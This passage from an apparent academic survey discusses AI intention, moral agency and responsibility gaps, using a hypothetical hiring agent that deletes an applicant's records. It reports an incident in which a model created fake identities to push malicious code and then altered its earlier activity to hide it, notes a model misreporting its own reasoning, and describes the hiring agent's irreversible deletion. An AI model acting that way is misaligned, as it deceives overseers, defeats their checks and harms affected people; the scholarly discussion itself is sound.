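The evidence from smaller models is mixed. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same couplet to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which ended it with "a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised. But it did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which Python indexes as 1. A feature for that "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it.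 When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and its program failed the test.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this sort of planning universal, based on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added that difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

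Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the last word of the first line and the line break separately and reached a narrower conclusion. In the larger models, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, this made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme in 63% of completions, but it had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Throughout the second line, those models relied on the last word of the first line.

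The two results are compatible, because Maar and colleagues used whichever position worked best, including the last word. Changing how a model represents the word it has to rhyme with will change the rhyme, even if the model has not yet chosen one. But Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the models fill in the ending again. The models produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the earlier words had been leading up to it.

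How far ahead models plan also varies. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that some Qwen-3 models represent a planned word and that this representation shapes the words before it, but that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that models keep information about correct continuations they did not use.

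These experiments weaken the argument that generating text one token at a time keeps a model from committing to a plan. They do not show that a plan means anything to the model. Even the "rabbit" plan falls short of an intention in Bratman's sense, because "habit" was also active and the model may not have settled how to end the line. The plans also cover only a line of verse or code, while the hiring agent's task takes many steps. Newer models may plan further ahead, since several of these studies found that planning increases with model size.

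Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues supports Keshet's doubts about self-attribution. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but its internal activity showed one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. The hiring agent's explanation of why it deleted the records could be just as unreliable. People also misreport their reasons, so such errors do not by themselves show that a model cannot own its actions.

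### The system's conduct as evidence about people

A court may need to assign fault long before philosophers agree about intrinsic intentionality. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts use an AI system's observable conduct as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person or saying it has a guilty mind.

They imagine a user who asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and may not have known about the copying, and the developer can say the product has many lawful uses.

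Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine three features of the system, each of which stands in for an element of fault. Applied to the deleted records, they might work as follows:

- Goal-directedness stands in for intent. The court would ask what the agent was pursuing, which leads to the people who set the deadline and the engineers who trained it to value speed.
- Predictive processing stands in for foresight. If the agent's log warned that the deletion was irreversible, this would suggest that the provider could have foreseen the danger.
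- Safety architecture stands in for the standard of care. The court would ask whether the provider built in a confirmation step or a backup, and whether the company switched it off.

The court would then place these findings in a graph of the causal links between people, organisations and AI systems, and use it to divide culpability among them. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to Roman law, under which a slave was not a legal person but creditors could sue the master over the slave's business dealings. The master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered. For other dealings connected with a fund that the slave managed, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund.

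A court should be careful when inferring human fault from the system's conduct. A warning in the log shows that the model could produce it, but people at the provider may not have read it. The warning is better evidence that they could have discovered the danger by testing than that they knew about it. A court can learn more about human fault from the missing backup, since it was up to people at the provider or the company to decide whether to provide one.

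### Intention without responsibility

Under Ward and colleagues' definition and Dennett's stance, the hiring agent intended to delete the records. Bratman's theory agrees if the agent's log shows the right pattern of planning. Keshet could accept all three as descriptions of the agent's behaviour and still deny that the agent made a commitment of its own. None of the three accounts implies that the agent intended to deprive April of her evidence, unless one adds indirect intent.

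But even a real intention to delete the records would not make the agent responsible. A two-year-old who empties a drawer to reach a toy intends to empty it, but we don't blame the child for the mess. To blame someone fairly, we must also think they could have understood the reasons against what they did and acted on those reasons.

Responsibility doesn't always require intention either. If an employee deleted the old applications without checking whether anyone needed them, April could reasonably blame that employee for carelessness, even if the employee had never heard of her. She could also reasonably blame a manager for carelessness if the manager gave the agent permission to delete records and didn't arrange a backup.

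## Moral agency: what it takes to be held responsible

A two-year-old who bites another child has done something harmful but is not to blame in the way an adult would be. The term "moral agent" can hide this difference because it can mean either a source of acts that we can judge right or wrong, or someone who can fairly bear responsibility for such acts. The toddler is a moral agent only in the first, weaker sense.

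Fritz, Brandt and colleagues observe that philosophical and sociological work on technology increasingly describes AI systems as "(moral) agents". This description may be harmless in the weaker sense. If the hiring agent ranks applicants by commute in a segregated city, the ranking is unfair to April whether or not anyone deserves blame for it. The problem arises when someone infers from "the agent treated April unfairly" that "the agent is to blame".

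Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, describes a popular scale by James Moor that runs from the weaker sense to the stronger one:

- An ethical impact agent does things that have ethical consequences, as most or all autonomous systems do.
- An implicit ethical agent has a design that takes ethics into account. Moor's example is a cash machine.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical problems and work out solutions for itself.
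- A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The hiring agent is at least an ethical impact agent. It is controversial whether the agent could be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one. Véliz thinks only full ethical agents can be explicit ones.

One can also describe a machine's moral effects without calling it an agent. Brey (2014) uses "moral factors" for the parts of a network that have moral implications. These would include the hiring agent, the applicant database and the Friday deadline. Brey accepts that future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but expects them to lack other important features of human agents.

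### The standard argument

Arguments against holding AI systems responsible usually have the same form, with X standing for some capacity:

1. To bear responsibility fairly, a being must have X.
2. Current AI systems lack X.
3. Therefore, current AI systems cannot fairly bear responsibility.

The conclusion follows whatever X is, as long as X means the same thing in both premises. The more demanding X is, the easier it is to show that AI systems lack it, and the harder it is to show that responsibility requires it.

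### Reasons and ownership

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own.

Responding to reasons involves recognising them and acting on them. Fischer and Ravizza set a fairly high standard for recognition. A person's judgements about what counts as a reason, including some moral reasons, must form a pattern that others can understand. Their standard for action is much lower. It requires only that some strong reason would have led the same process to a different choice.

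Suppose an employee deletes the old applications to save time. He understands that a pending complaint or a legal duty to retain records would be a reason to keep them, and he would have kept them if his job had depended on it. He is responsible for the deletion even though he ignored April's complaint, because his way of deciding could have responded to it.

Ownership depends on how the person came to have that way of deciding. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a decision process their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. This involves seeing that their choices affect the world, accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices, and basing this view of themselves on suitable evidence. A decision process that a surgeon secretly implanted in Herbert's brain might respond well to reasons, but it would not be his own.

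Few people dispute that a responsible agent must respond to moral reasons, and *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) calls this requirement universally agreed. Ownership, which requires agents to accept that others may fairly blame them, is more contentious. A philosopher who sincerely believes that nobody ever deserves blame does not meet this requirement, but it would be odd if this excused her from blame for stealing a colleague's work.

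Véliz argues that current AI systems lack these capacities, because nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. She describes algorithms that found customers for low-quality for-profit colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms could neither consider whether it was right to prey on these people nor leave for more ethical work. She adds that a chess program that morally objected to chess could at least switch itself off in protest.

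This is harder to defend for language models. If Herbert tells the hiring agent that April needs her old application for a complaint, the agent may well keep the record without being reprogrammed. Models also refuse some tasks, as GPT-4 did in one of Ward and colleagues' trials. Even if the provider trained the model to refuse, that alone doesn't show that the model can't respond to reasons, because parents also train their children to refuse some things.

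An investigator would learn more by varying the reasons, for example by checking whether the agent also keeps records that a patient needs for treatment or a stranger needs to prove her age, and whether it ignores trivial requests that contain the word "complaint". Consistent results would be evidence of the kind of pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. Keshet's example of a model that defends promise-keeping in one conversation and promise-breaking in another suggests that the pattern may be inconsistent.

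A model's misconduct is not good evidence that it lacks the capacity for moral agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The model apparently treated the challenge as an obstacle to get around. But a human fraudster might do the same, and we would still blame him because he could have recognised what was wrong with the fraud and stopped.

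It seems clearer that current systems lack ownership. The hiring agent can produce the sentence "I take responsibility for deleting the records", but Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with addition showed that a model's account of its own workings can be wrong, so the sentence is weak evidence that the agent has a well-founded view of itself. Almost everyone accepts that responsibility requires responding to moral reasons, but it is becoming less obvious that AI systems can't do this. They more clearly lack ownership, but philosophers are more likely to dispute that responsibility requires it.

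### Sentience

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz adapts this idea to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and insult people as we do, but would never feel empathy, guilt or pain. She thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in a limited way, because they make some of the same decisions as people but feel nothing.

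Véliz argues that neither could be a moral agent. To act for a moral reason, a being must understand why the reason matters, and to understand why pain matters, it must know what it is like to be hurt. This requires sentience, which she defines as the capacity to experience at least pleasure and pain. If a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason the woman gave.

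This doesn't require having felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, and someone who has never been poor knows enough about suffering to dread extreme poverty.

The argument is most convincing for wrongs that cause pain. April's rejection would have been wrong even if she had found a better job the next day and never learned of the discrimination. Understanding why requires a grasp of fairness, and it is less clear how experiencing pain contributes to that. Véliz also claims, more broadly, that beings without feelings cannot value anything, so an AI system's "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Kantians disagree because they think recognising a duty can be enough to move someone. The premise that responsibility requires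 sentience therefore depends partly on a centuries-old dispute about motivation.

The zombie example supports this premise less than it first seems to. The zombie would answer objections, apologise and change its plans exactly as a person would. Someone who thinks responding to reasons consists only of such behaviour will conclude that the zombie responds to them. To deny this, one must already believe that responding to reasons requires feeling.

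Véliz admits that she cannot prove the premise that current AI systems lack sentience, but she cannot prove that rocks lack it either. She puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms can feel, and suspects that a machine would need a body similar to ours. This is a sensible default, but Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that there are no agreed measures of consciousness or pain, so it would be difficult to tell if the default had become wrong.

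Véliz also makes a practical argument. If we blame algorithms, the people who designed, commissioned and were supposed to supervise them may escape blame, and so have less reason to be careful. That is a good reason to keep looking for the people involved, but it doesn't show that a machine could not be to blame as well, since two burglars can both be fully to blame for the same burglary.

### Intentions from designers

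The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. In her view, they are not neutral tools, because their makers set them up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, which gives them a kind of intentionality and shapes what their users can do. But she thought that this intentionality comes from the designers and users, and that computer systems don't freely form their own intentions to act the way human agents do.

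Johnson's point is easy to see with a cash machine, which gives out money because a bank intended it to. The hiring agent's ranking by commute is harder to trace to anyone's intention, since nobody at the provider or the company meant to rank people by where they live. Fourie describes a similar problem with instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach its programmed goals.

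A defender of Johnson could answer that the company supplied the purpose, to invite twenty people, and that the agent only found a means. But employees also get many of their purposes from their employers. If a manager told an employee to find twenty candidates by Friday and the employee excluded every applicant from April's neighbourhood, the employee would be responsible for choosing that means.

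Véliz points out in a footnote that human intentions also have outside sources, which is another problem for Johnson's requirement that intentions not derive from others. But someone with a religious upbringing may later feel dissatisfied and change the course of her life. On this view, what matters is whether she can revise what others gave her, and Véliz thinks an algorithm cannot do this because it has no feelings to prompt it. Her answer replaces Johnson's requirement with a requirement of sentience.

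Some outside influences excuse people. If a hypnotist makes Herbert steal a laptop, we blame the hypnotist because the hypnosis bypassed Herbert's judgement. Training a model is different, because there was no earlier judgement to bypass. Training is more like forming a character from scratch, and philosophers disagree about whether a being can be responsible for its actions if someone else formed its character that way.

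Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that robots cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires because they are products of engineering. If they are right, no improvement to an engineered robot would make it morally responsible. Gudmunsen thinks that design usually prevents this autonomy, but that some special kinds of design might not. According to *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a program is not a moral agent if it cannot modify its own table of instructions. The hiring agent is hard to classify by this test because its parameters are fixed but it may be able to write notes and programs for itself.

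### A child, a psychopath and a company

A capacity that responsibility really requires should not rule out anyone who is clearly responsible. The requirement is also less convincing if it leaves the difference between responsible and non-responsible beings unexplained. Three hard cases put different pressure on the three requirements:

| Case | Reasons and ownership | Sentience | Intentions not derived from others |
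|---|---|---|---|
| Young child | Little trouble | Little trouble | Serious trouble |
| Psychopath | Serious trouble | Some trouble | Little trouble |
| Company | Some trouble | Serious trouble | Serious trouble |

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, we don't blame a young child as we would an adult because the child cannot yet recognise many moral reasons. The child also feels pain, but this doesn't contradict Véliz, who holds only that sentience is necessary for responsibility. Johnson's requirement has difficulty with an adult whose parents deliberately raised her to be honest. If she reports a fraud at work, her intention to report it derives partly from them, but she still deserves the praise.

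Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can describe what other people consider wrong, but they feel no remorse. Véliz agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons *as* moral reasons. A psychopath who cannot recognise any moral reasons would not meet Fischer and Ravizza's requirement either. Yet many people would find it hard to accept that such a person is not to blame for swindling pensioners out of their savings. A lower standard, requiring only that someone know what others object to and be able to stop, could include him. But a language model can also describe what people object to, so this standard would make it harder to exclude AI systems.

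Psychopaths feel pain, which suggests that moral emotions such as guilt matter more directly to moral agency than sentience does. Véliz replies that moral emotions depend on sentience. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so they may in some respects be less sentient than other people.

Companies are the hardest case for the view that responsibility requires sentience. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found terrible safety procedures throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. If the company itself was to blame, then something can be responsible without feeling anything. The company also got its intentions from the people who founded and ran it,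 so it seems to fail Johnson's requirement for responsibility too. Fischer and Ravizza's account fits companies better, because a company can consider moral objections and change its policy, though it is unclear what it would mean for a company to own its way of deciding.

One can keep sentience and underived intentions as requirements for moral responsibility by denying that companies are ever responsible. According to Fourie, the philosopher Manuel Velasquez defended a version of this view, holding that corporate actions always originate in a company's members, who are conscious and have real intentions. For Velasquez, the company itself has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, by analogy or because the law treats it as having them.

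### Mind-less morality

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders argue that a moral agent does not need a mind. To their three criteria for agency, they add a test for good and evil. An observer chooses which features of the system to record and sets a threshold on them. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. The test works especially well for software, because the features are often numbers.

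An auditor could apply such a test to the hiring agent by measuring what share of applicants from each ethnic group it invites to interview. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold so that the lowest share must be at least 80% of the highest. If the agent invites 10% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants, the ratio is 60%, and the agent counts as evil. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the agent has beliefs, feelings or free will.

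Floridi and Sanders think this approach has considerable advantages. It lets people identify a harmful system and modify or remove it without first settling debates about machine minds, and it also covers animals and organisations. They acknowledge that having to count artificial agents as moral agents is a drawback. Floridi later defended the same position in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*.

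They use "accountable" in an unusual sense. Véliz quotes them as saying that an agent is morally accountable for something "if the agent is the source of" it, while moral responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Accountability in this sense is closer to causal responsibility than to being an appropriate target of blame.

Véliz objects that identifying someone as a moral agent already means that we can evaluate them as responsible. Schmitz and Bryson make the same point by comparing deleting a bad program to swatting a fly, which we don't do to hold the fly responsible.

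The threshold is also crude. A single violation makes an agent evil, so almost every adult would count as evil, as would a hiring agent that failed one audit in a thousand. The test seems better suited to classifying actions than agents. Floridi and Sanders do not claim that artificial moral agents bear responsibility in the full sense, so their view is compatible with the conclusion of the standard argument. They mainly disagree with its defenders about what should be called a moral agent.

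### Can we blame without checking for consciousness?

Gudmunsen uses "moral agent" in the full sense, and requires moral agents to be intentional, autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. But he denies that they must be conscious. His main argument, which he calls the Epistemic Challenge, is that people competently recognise each other as moral agents without knowing whether anyone else is conscious. For example, when April decides that Herbert treated her unfairly, she considers what he knew and why he acted, without first establishing that he is conscious.

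Gudmunsen considers two objections. One is that April does know Herbert is conscious, or at least has very good grounds for thinking so. The other is that a concept can include a condition that is hard to check. For example, people could recognise gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, yet nothing is gold unless its atoms have 79 protons.

He answers by restricting the argument to non-humans. We don't know whether non-humans are conscious, and he draws on arguments that for many animals the matter is indeterminate. The restriction handles April's knowledge of Herbert well, but it also removes most of the evidence that we are competent at recognising moral agents. People rarely treat an animal as a moral agent. They can justify excluding a crab by its inability to consider moral reasons, so the exclusion doesn't show whether consciousness is also necessary. The clearest cases of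 people blaming something non-human involve companies, and philosophers disagree about whether companies are really to blame.

The challenge has some force against Véliz. If consciousness were essential to moral agency, it would be strange that we pay so little attention to it when we blame people. But we may simply take consciousness for granted, just as we assume there will be a tomorrow when we promise to meet someone then.

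Gudmunsen does not think that dropping the requirement of consciousness makes today's systems responsible. He argues that a machine could respond to moral reasons by deferring to other people's moral judgements, but that this deference would prevent it from being responsible. A person who returned a lost wallet only because a friend told her it was right would have a related problem, because she would not have seen for herself why it was right. He thinks the most promising way to create artificial moral agents would be to let them evolve, so that their values would not come from a designer.

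### From companies to machines

List also thinks that a machine could bear responsibility. His argument starts with companies and other organised groups, some of which he considers agents in their own right. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by attributing goals and beliefs to it, and international relations scholars do the same with states. List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. This doesn't apply to a random crowd of pedestrians, because treating the crowd as an agent would explain nothing.

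Being an agent in this sense requires only something like beliefs, something like goals and the ability to act on them. A dog meets this standard. To be fit to bear responsibility, List says, an agent must also meet three conditions:

- It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it.
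- It has enough control to choose between its options.

A well-organised company can meet all three, for instance through an ethics committee that has the power to stop a project. Such a company is "conversable", a term List takes from Philip Pettit, meaning that others can challenge it with moral reasons and get reasons back, which they cannot do with a dog. None of the conditions requires an agent to be biological, so List concludes that an AI system could in principle meet them too. He even describes group agents as AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware.

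Critics can accept the parallel between machines and collective agents and still deny that either is morally responsible. List notes that Hakli and Mäkelä argue this about robots and collective agents. Anyone who agrees with Velasquez that companies are not morally responsible will not see the comparison as a reason to hold machines responsible.

Another reply accepts that companies can be responsible but denies that the comparison extends to AI systems, because an ethics committee responds to moral reasons only through the people on it. List anticipates this and answers that what matters is whether the company as a whole is conversable, however it achieves this. But suppose Herbert's company replaced its committee members one by one with language models. At first the committee would be a mixed group of humans and AI systems, and the programme of the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial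 Intelligence and Collective Agency* included a talk on whether such a group could be blameworthy. Once all the members were models, the company might still reply to April's complaint with reasons, but whether it responded to her reasons would depend on whether the models did. The example of the company therefore cannot settle whether models respond to moral reasons. It does show that an agent need not be a single living body, which is enough for List's claim that AI responsibility is possible in principle.

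List also considers the objection that there are always people behind an AI system, so any responsibility must be theirs. He replies that parents help make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. People are responsible for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they operated, authorised or designed it. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a provider can retrain an AI system, test thousands of copies of it and switch it off. These powers give the provider responsibilities that parents don't have for their adult children.

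List doesn't claim that existing systems meet his three conditions. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

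### Changing the question

In 2020, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed that philosophers ask whether, and how far, we should include machines in practices where we normally assume participants are moral agents, instead of debating whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency. They found that debate conceptually confused and of little practical use, because one side requires mental states for moral agency and the other defines it by function.

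People can use some of these practices without the others. At a hearing on April's complaint, the panel might question the hiring agent about its ranking and treat the answers as evidence, without demanding an apology from the agent or punishing it. Behdadi and Munthe's approach lets people decide on each practice separately, based on its purpose, and the hearing can start without settling whether the hiring agent is a moral agent.

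Véliz finds this unsatisfying. She says we have a practical reason to ask whether AI systems are moral agents, since if they aren't, someone else must take responsibility for what they do. The new question also can't fully replace the old one. One purpose of blame is to treat wrongdoers as they deserve, and it is hard to say whether a machine should be part of that practice without knowing whether it can deserve anything. The old question matters much less when the purpose of blame is to gather information or prevent a repeat of the harm.

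### What penalties can do

Schmitz and Bryson write that digital systems "can never be rationally treated as either legal or moral agents", which is a stronger claim than any version of the standard argument that covers only current systems. Their argument is about penalties, so it does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

According to Schmitz and Bryson, holding people responsible serves to maintain and improve society. This works only if they reliably care about what happens to them. Humans dislike losing money, status, freedom and time from a limited life, and they cannot switch these dislikes off. They can also understand rules and negotiate about them. Schmitz and Bryson think only adult humans have both traits. Other social animals have lasting aversions but cannot discuss the law, while an AI system may be able to process the law but has no aversion that others can count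 on.

A developer could train the hiring agent to avoid penalties. But the developer, the company or a hacker could just as easily remove this tendency, or delete the agent's memory of past penalties. Threatening the agent with deletion would therefore not reliably protect the next applicant, whereas threatening the company with a fine would, because the people who run it want to keep the money.

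This is a convincing reason not to rely on penalties for current AI systems, but "never" is harder to justify. Schmitz and Bryson consider a system whose motivation nobody could alter. They reply that it would still be a poor component for a government bureaucracy, because it would lack the diversity of human officials and because digital systems can grow and change on scales that humans can't match. But a system could be unsuitable for that role and still be a moral agent.

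The argument also assumes that responsibility exists for its social benefits. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve blame regardless of its effects could blame a dying man whom no penalty can influence. Conversely, a dog may learn to stay off the sofa to avoid a scolding, but that does not make it a moral agent. Schmitz and Bryson exclude the dog by also requiring moral agents to be able to negotiate about rules.

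### Legal agency without moral agency

Even if AI systems are not moral agents, the law could give them some powers and duties. Fourie's typology separates moral from legal agency, individual from collective, and human from non-human. The combinations give eight kinds, which Fourie sorts by how widely people accept them.

| Kind of agency | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | An adult person (conventional) | An AI system with moral agency (controversial) |
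| Individual, legal | A legally competent adult (conventional) | An animal or AI system with legal agency (controversial) |
| Collective, moral | A nation that shares guilt for an atrocity (contested) | A company that is itself to blame (contested) |
| Collective, legal | A nation that owes reparations (contested) | A company that can sue and make contracts (conventional) |

The distinction between legal and moral agency is useful because courts can treat something as a legal agent without settling whether it is a moral one. For example, they enforce contracts with companies, although philosophers still disagree about whether a company can be morally to blame.

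Fourie also distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, which is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn is a legal person who can inherit a house but lacks the legal agency to sell it. An AI system might have limited legal agency, such as the power to make certain contracts, without the full legal standing of an adult.

Fourie thinks legal agency may be worth considering for AI systems when nobody can adequately trace their persistent, hard-to-detect behaviour to a particular human decision. This would add a layer of accountability, and developers, owners and deployers would remain responsible. Schmitz and Bryson would reject even this, because they deny that treating a digital system as a legal agent could be rational. Their point about penalties is a serious difficulty for the proposal, and Fourie admits it is still unclear how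 such systems could bear duties or what should happen when they breach them.

If a court ordered the hiring agent itself to compensate April, the agent could pay her only with money that a person or company had provided. The law could require the deployer to fund an account or buy insurance for the agent, as List suggests for high-stakes systems.

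## The responsibility gap argument

If the hiring agent is not to blame for what happens to April, people will look for a person or company that is. According to the responsibility gap argument, sometimes there isn't one. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

### Matthias on learning machines

The argument goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which compares machines that learn with ordinary ones. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias explains this division by control. The operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, and this transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. A candle needs no written manual because everyone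 knows how candles burn, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own rules. Matthias imagines an office tower's lift system that learns by trial and error how to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has adjusted itself to the building since installation. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest possible overall waiting time, but it cannot use that proof to predict this particular wait. The wait was not an ordinary defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

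The argument has this structure:

1. A person is fairly responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, so they do not have enough control over it.
3. Therefore, they are not fairly responsible for harm that its learned behaviour causes.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
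5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias mostly defends the claim about prediction by describing how programmers have gradually lost control of their products. A programmer can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it. If it keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date. And if it acts where its makers cannot see it, they may not hear about a fault until it is too late to step in.

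A language model with fixed parameters avoids part of this problem, because the provider can test the same model that customers will use. But the tests cover only a small share of the situations that will arise in use. An agent that writes notes for itself may also behave in ways that no test revealed.

Matthias says little to support the claim that the machine is not responsible, though most philosophers accept it for current systems. The argument also needs the premise that someone *ought* to be responsible. Matthias gives an example in which this premise is false. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Few people would call this a gap, because nobody needs to be blamed for the loss. April's rejection is different because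 she was treated unfairly.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses a case in which it is hard to deny that we need someone to blame. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI system deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system made no targeting error, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge when an AI system does it.

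Sparrow first considers the programmers. If they were not negligent and warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who sent it into battle anyway took on the risk. He also thinks that the more autonomous a system is, the more it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers of a sufficiently autonomous system to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

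The commanding officer seems a better candidate, but Sparrow argues that blaming the officer becomes less fair as a weapon's autonomy increases, because the weapon chooses its own targets. He accepts that the officer is responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable. An officer who orders artillery fire, for example, takes the risk that some shells may land off target, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people.

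The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow holds that anything responsible must be an appropriate target of punishment, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that we found morally compelling. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

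Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. An army could declare that the officer is responsible, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control.

Like Véliz's requirement of sentience, Sparrow's claim about punishment would rule out companies, which cannot suffer either.

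Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously also seems too strong. A dog acts on its own desires, but we still blame an owner who lets a dangerous dog run loose in a playground. Sparrow could answer that a dog is not autonomous enough for his claim to apply. He thinks there is a middle region, where a being is too autonomous for the people who deployed it to be responsible for its actions but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. He places child soldiers there. In his view, the weapons of 2007 were not autonomous enough to be in this region. The hiring agent may not be either, because choosing its means without input does not by itself make its goals its own.

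### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow both ask who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this is only one of several problems:

| Gap | Main causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody is fairly to blame | Behaviour that is hard to predict, and a large number of contributors | A car in automated mode causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
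| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their decisions to each other | Opaque models and trade secrecy | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system helped her make |
| Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies | Discretion moves from officials to software and data specialists, often in private companies | A contractor cannot or will not explain errors in the software that a US state uses to allocate welfare benefits |
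| Active responsibility: people do not recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm | Lack of awareness, ability or motivation | A manager sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy from her product is not her job |

The two accountability gaps concern the duty to explain oneself, so they are gaps in answerability. They can exist even if nobody did anything wrong. If Herbert's new agent rejected April for a good reason that nobody could discover, no one would be to blame, but Herbert still could not tell her why she did not get an interview.

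The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who do not know their duty, like the manager in the table, from people who know it but cannot fulfil it. For example, soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or be unable to resist pressure from their superiors.

Large bureaucracies produced all four gaps long before machines could learn, partly because so many people contribute to each decision. This counts against Matthias's claim that learning machines create a wholly new problem, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that AI makes the old problem worse.

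### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Nobody can predict in detail how a learning machine will behave, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, points out that the kinds of accident such machines cause are often foreseeable. In the chapter's example, someone who uses a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will make a mistake, but he knows that it could hit a cyclist. If he doesn't know this, he should, because people have a duty to consider the possible harms of the things they use.

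Matthias anticipated part of this objection. He allows that one might predict a machine's behaviour statistically, for instance that 97% of lifts will perform within 1% of the optimum. But he thinks such predictions do not help to assign responsibility, because any particular lift could still fail.

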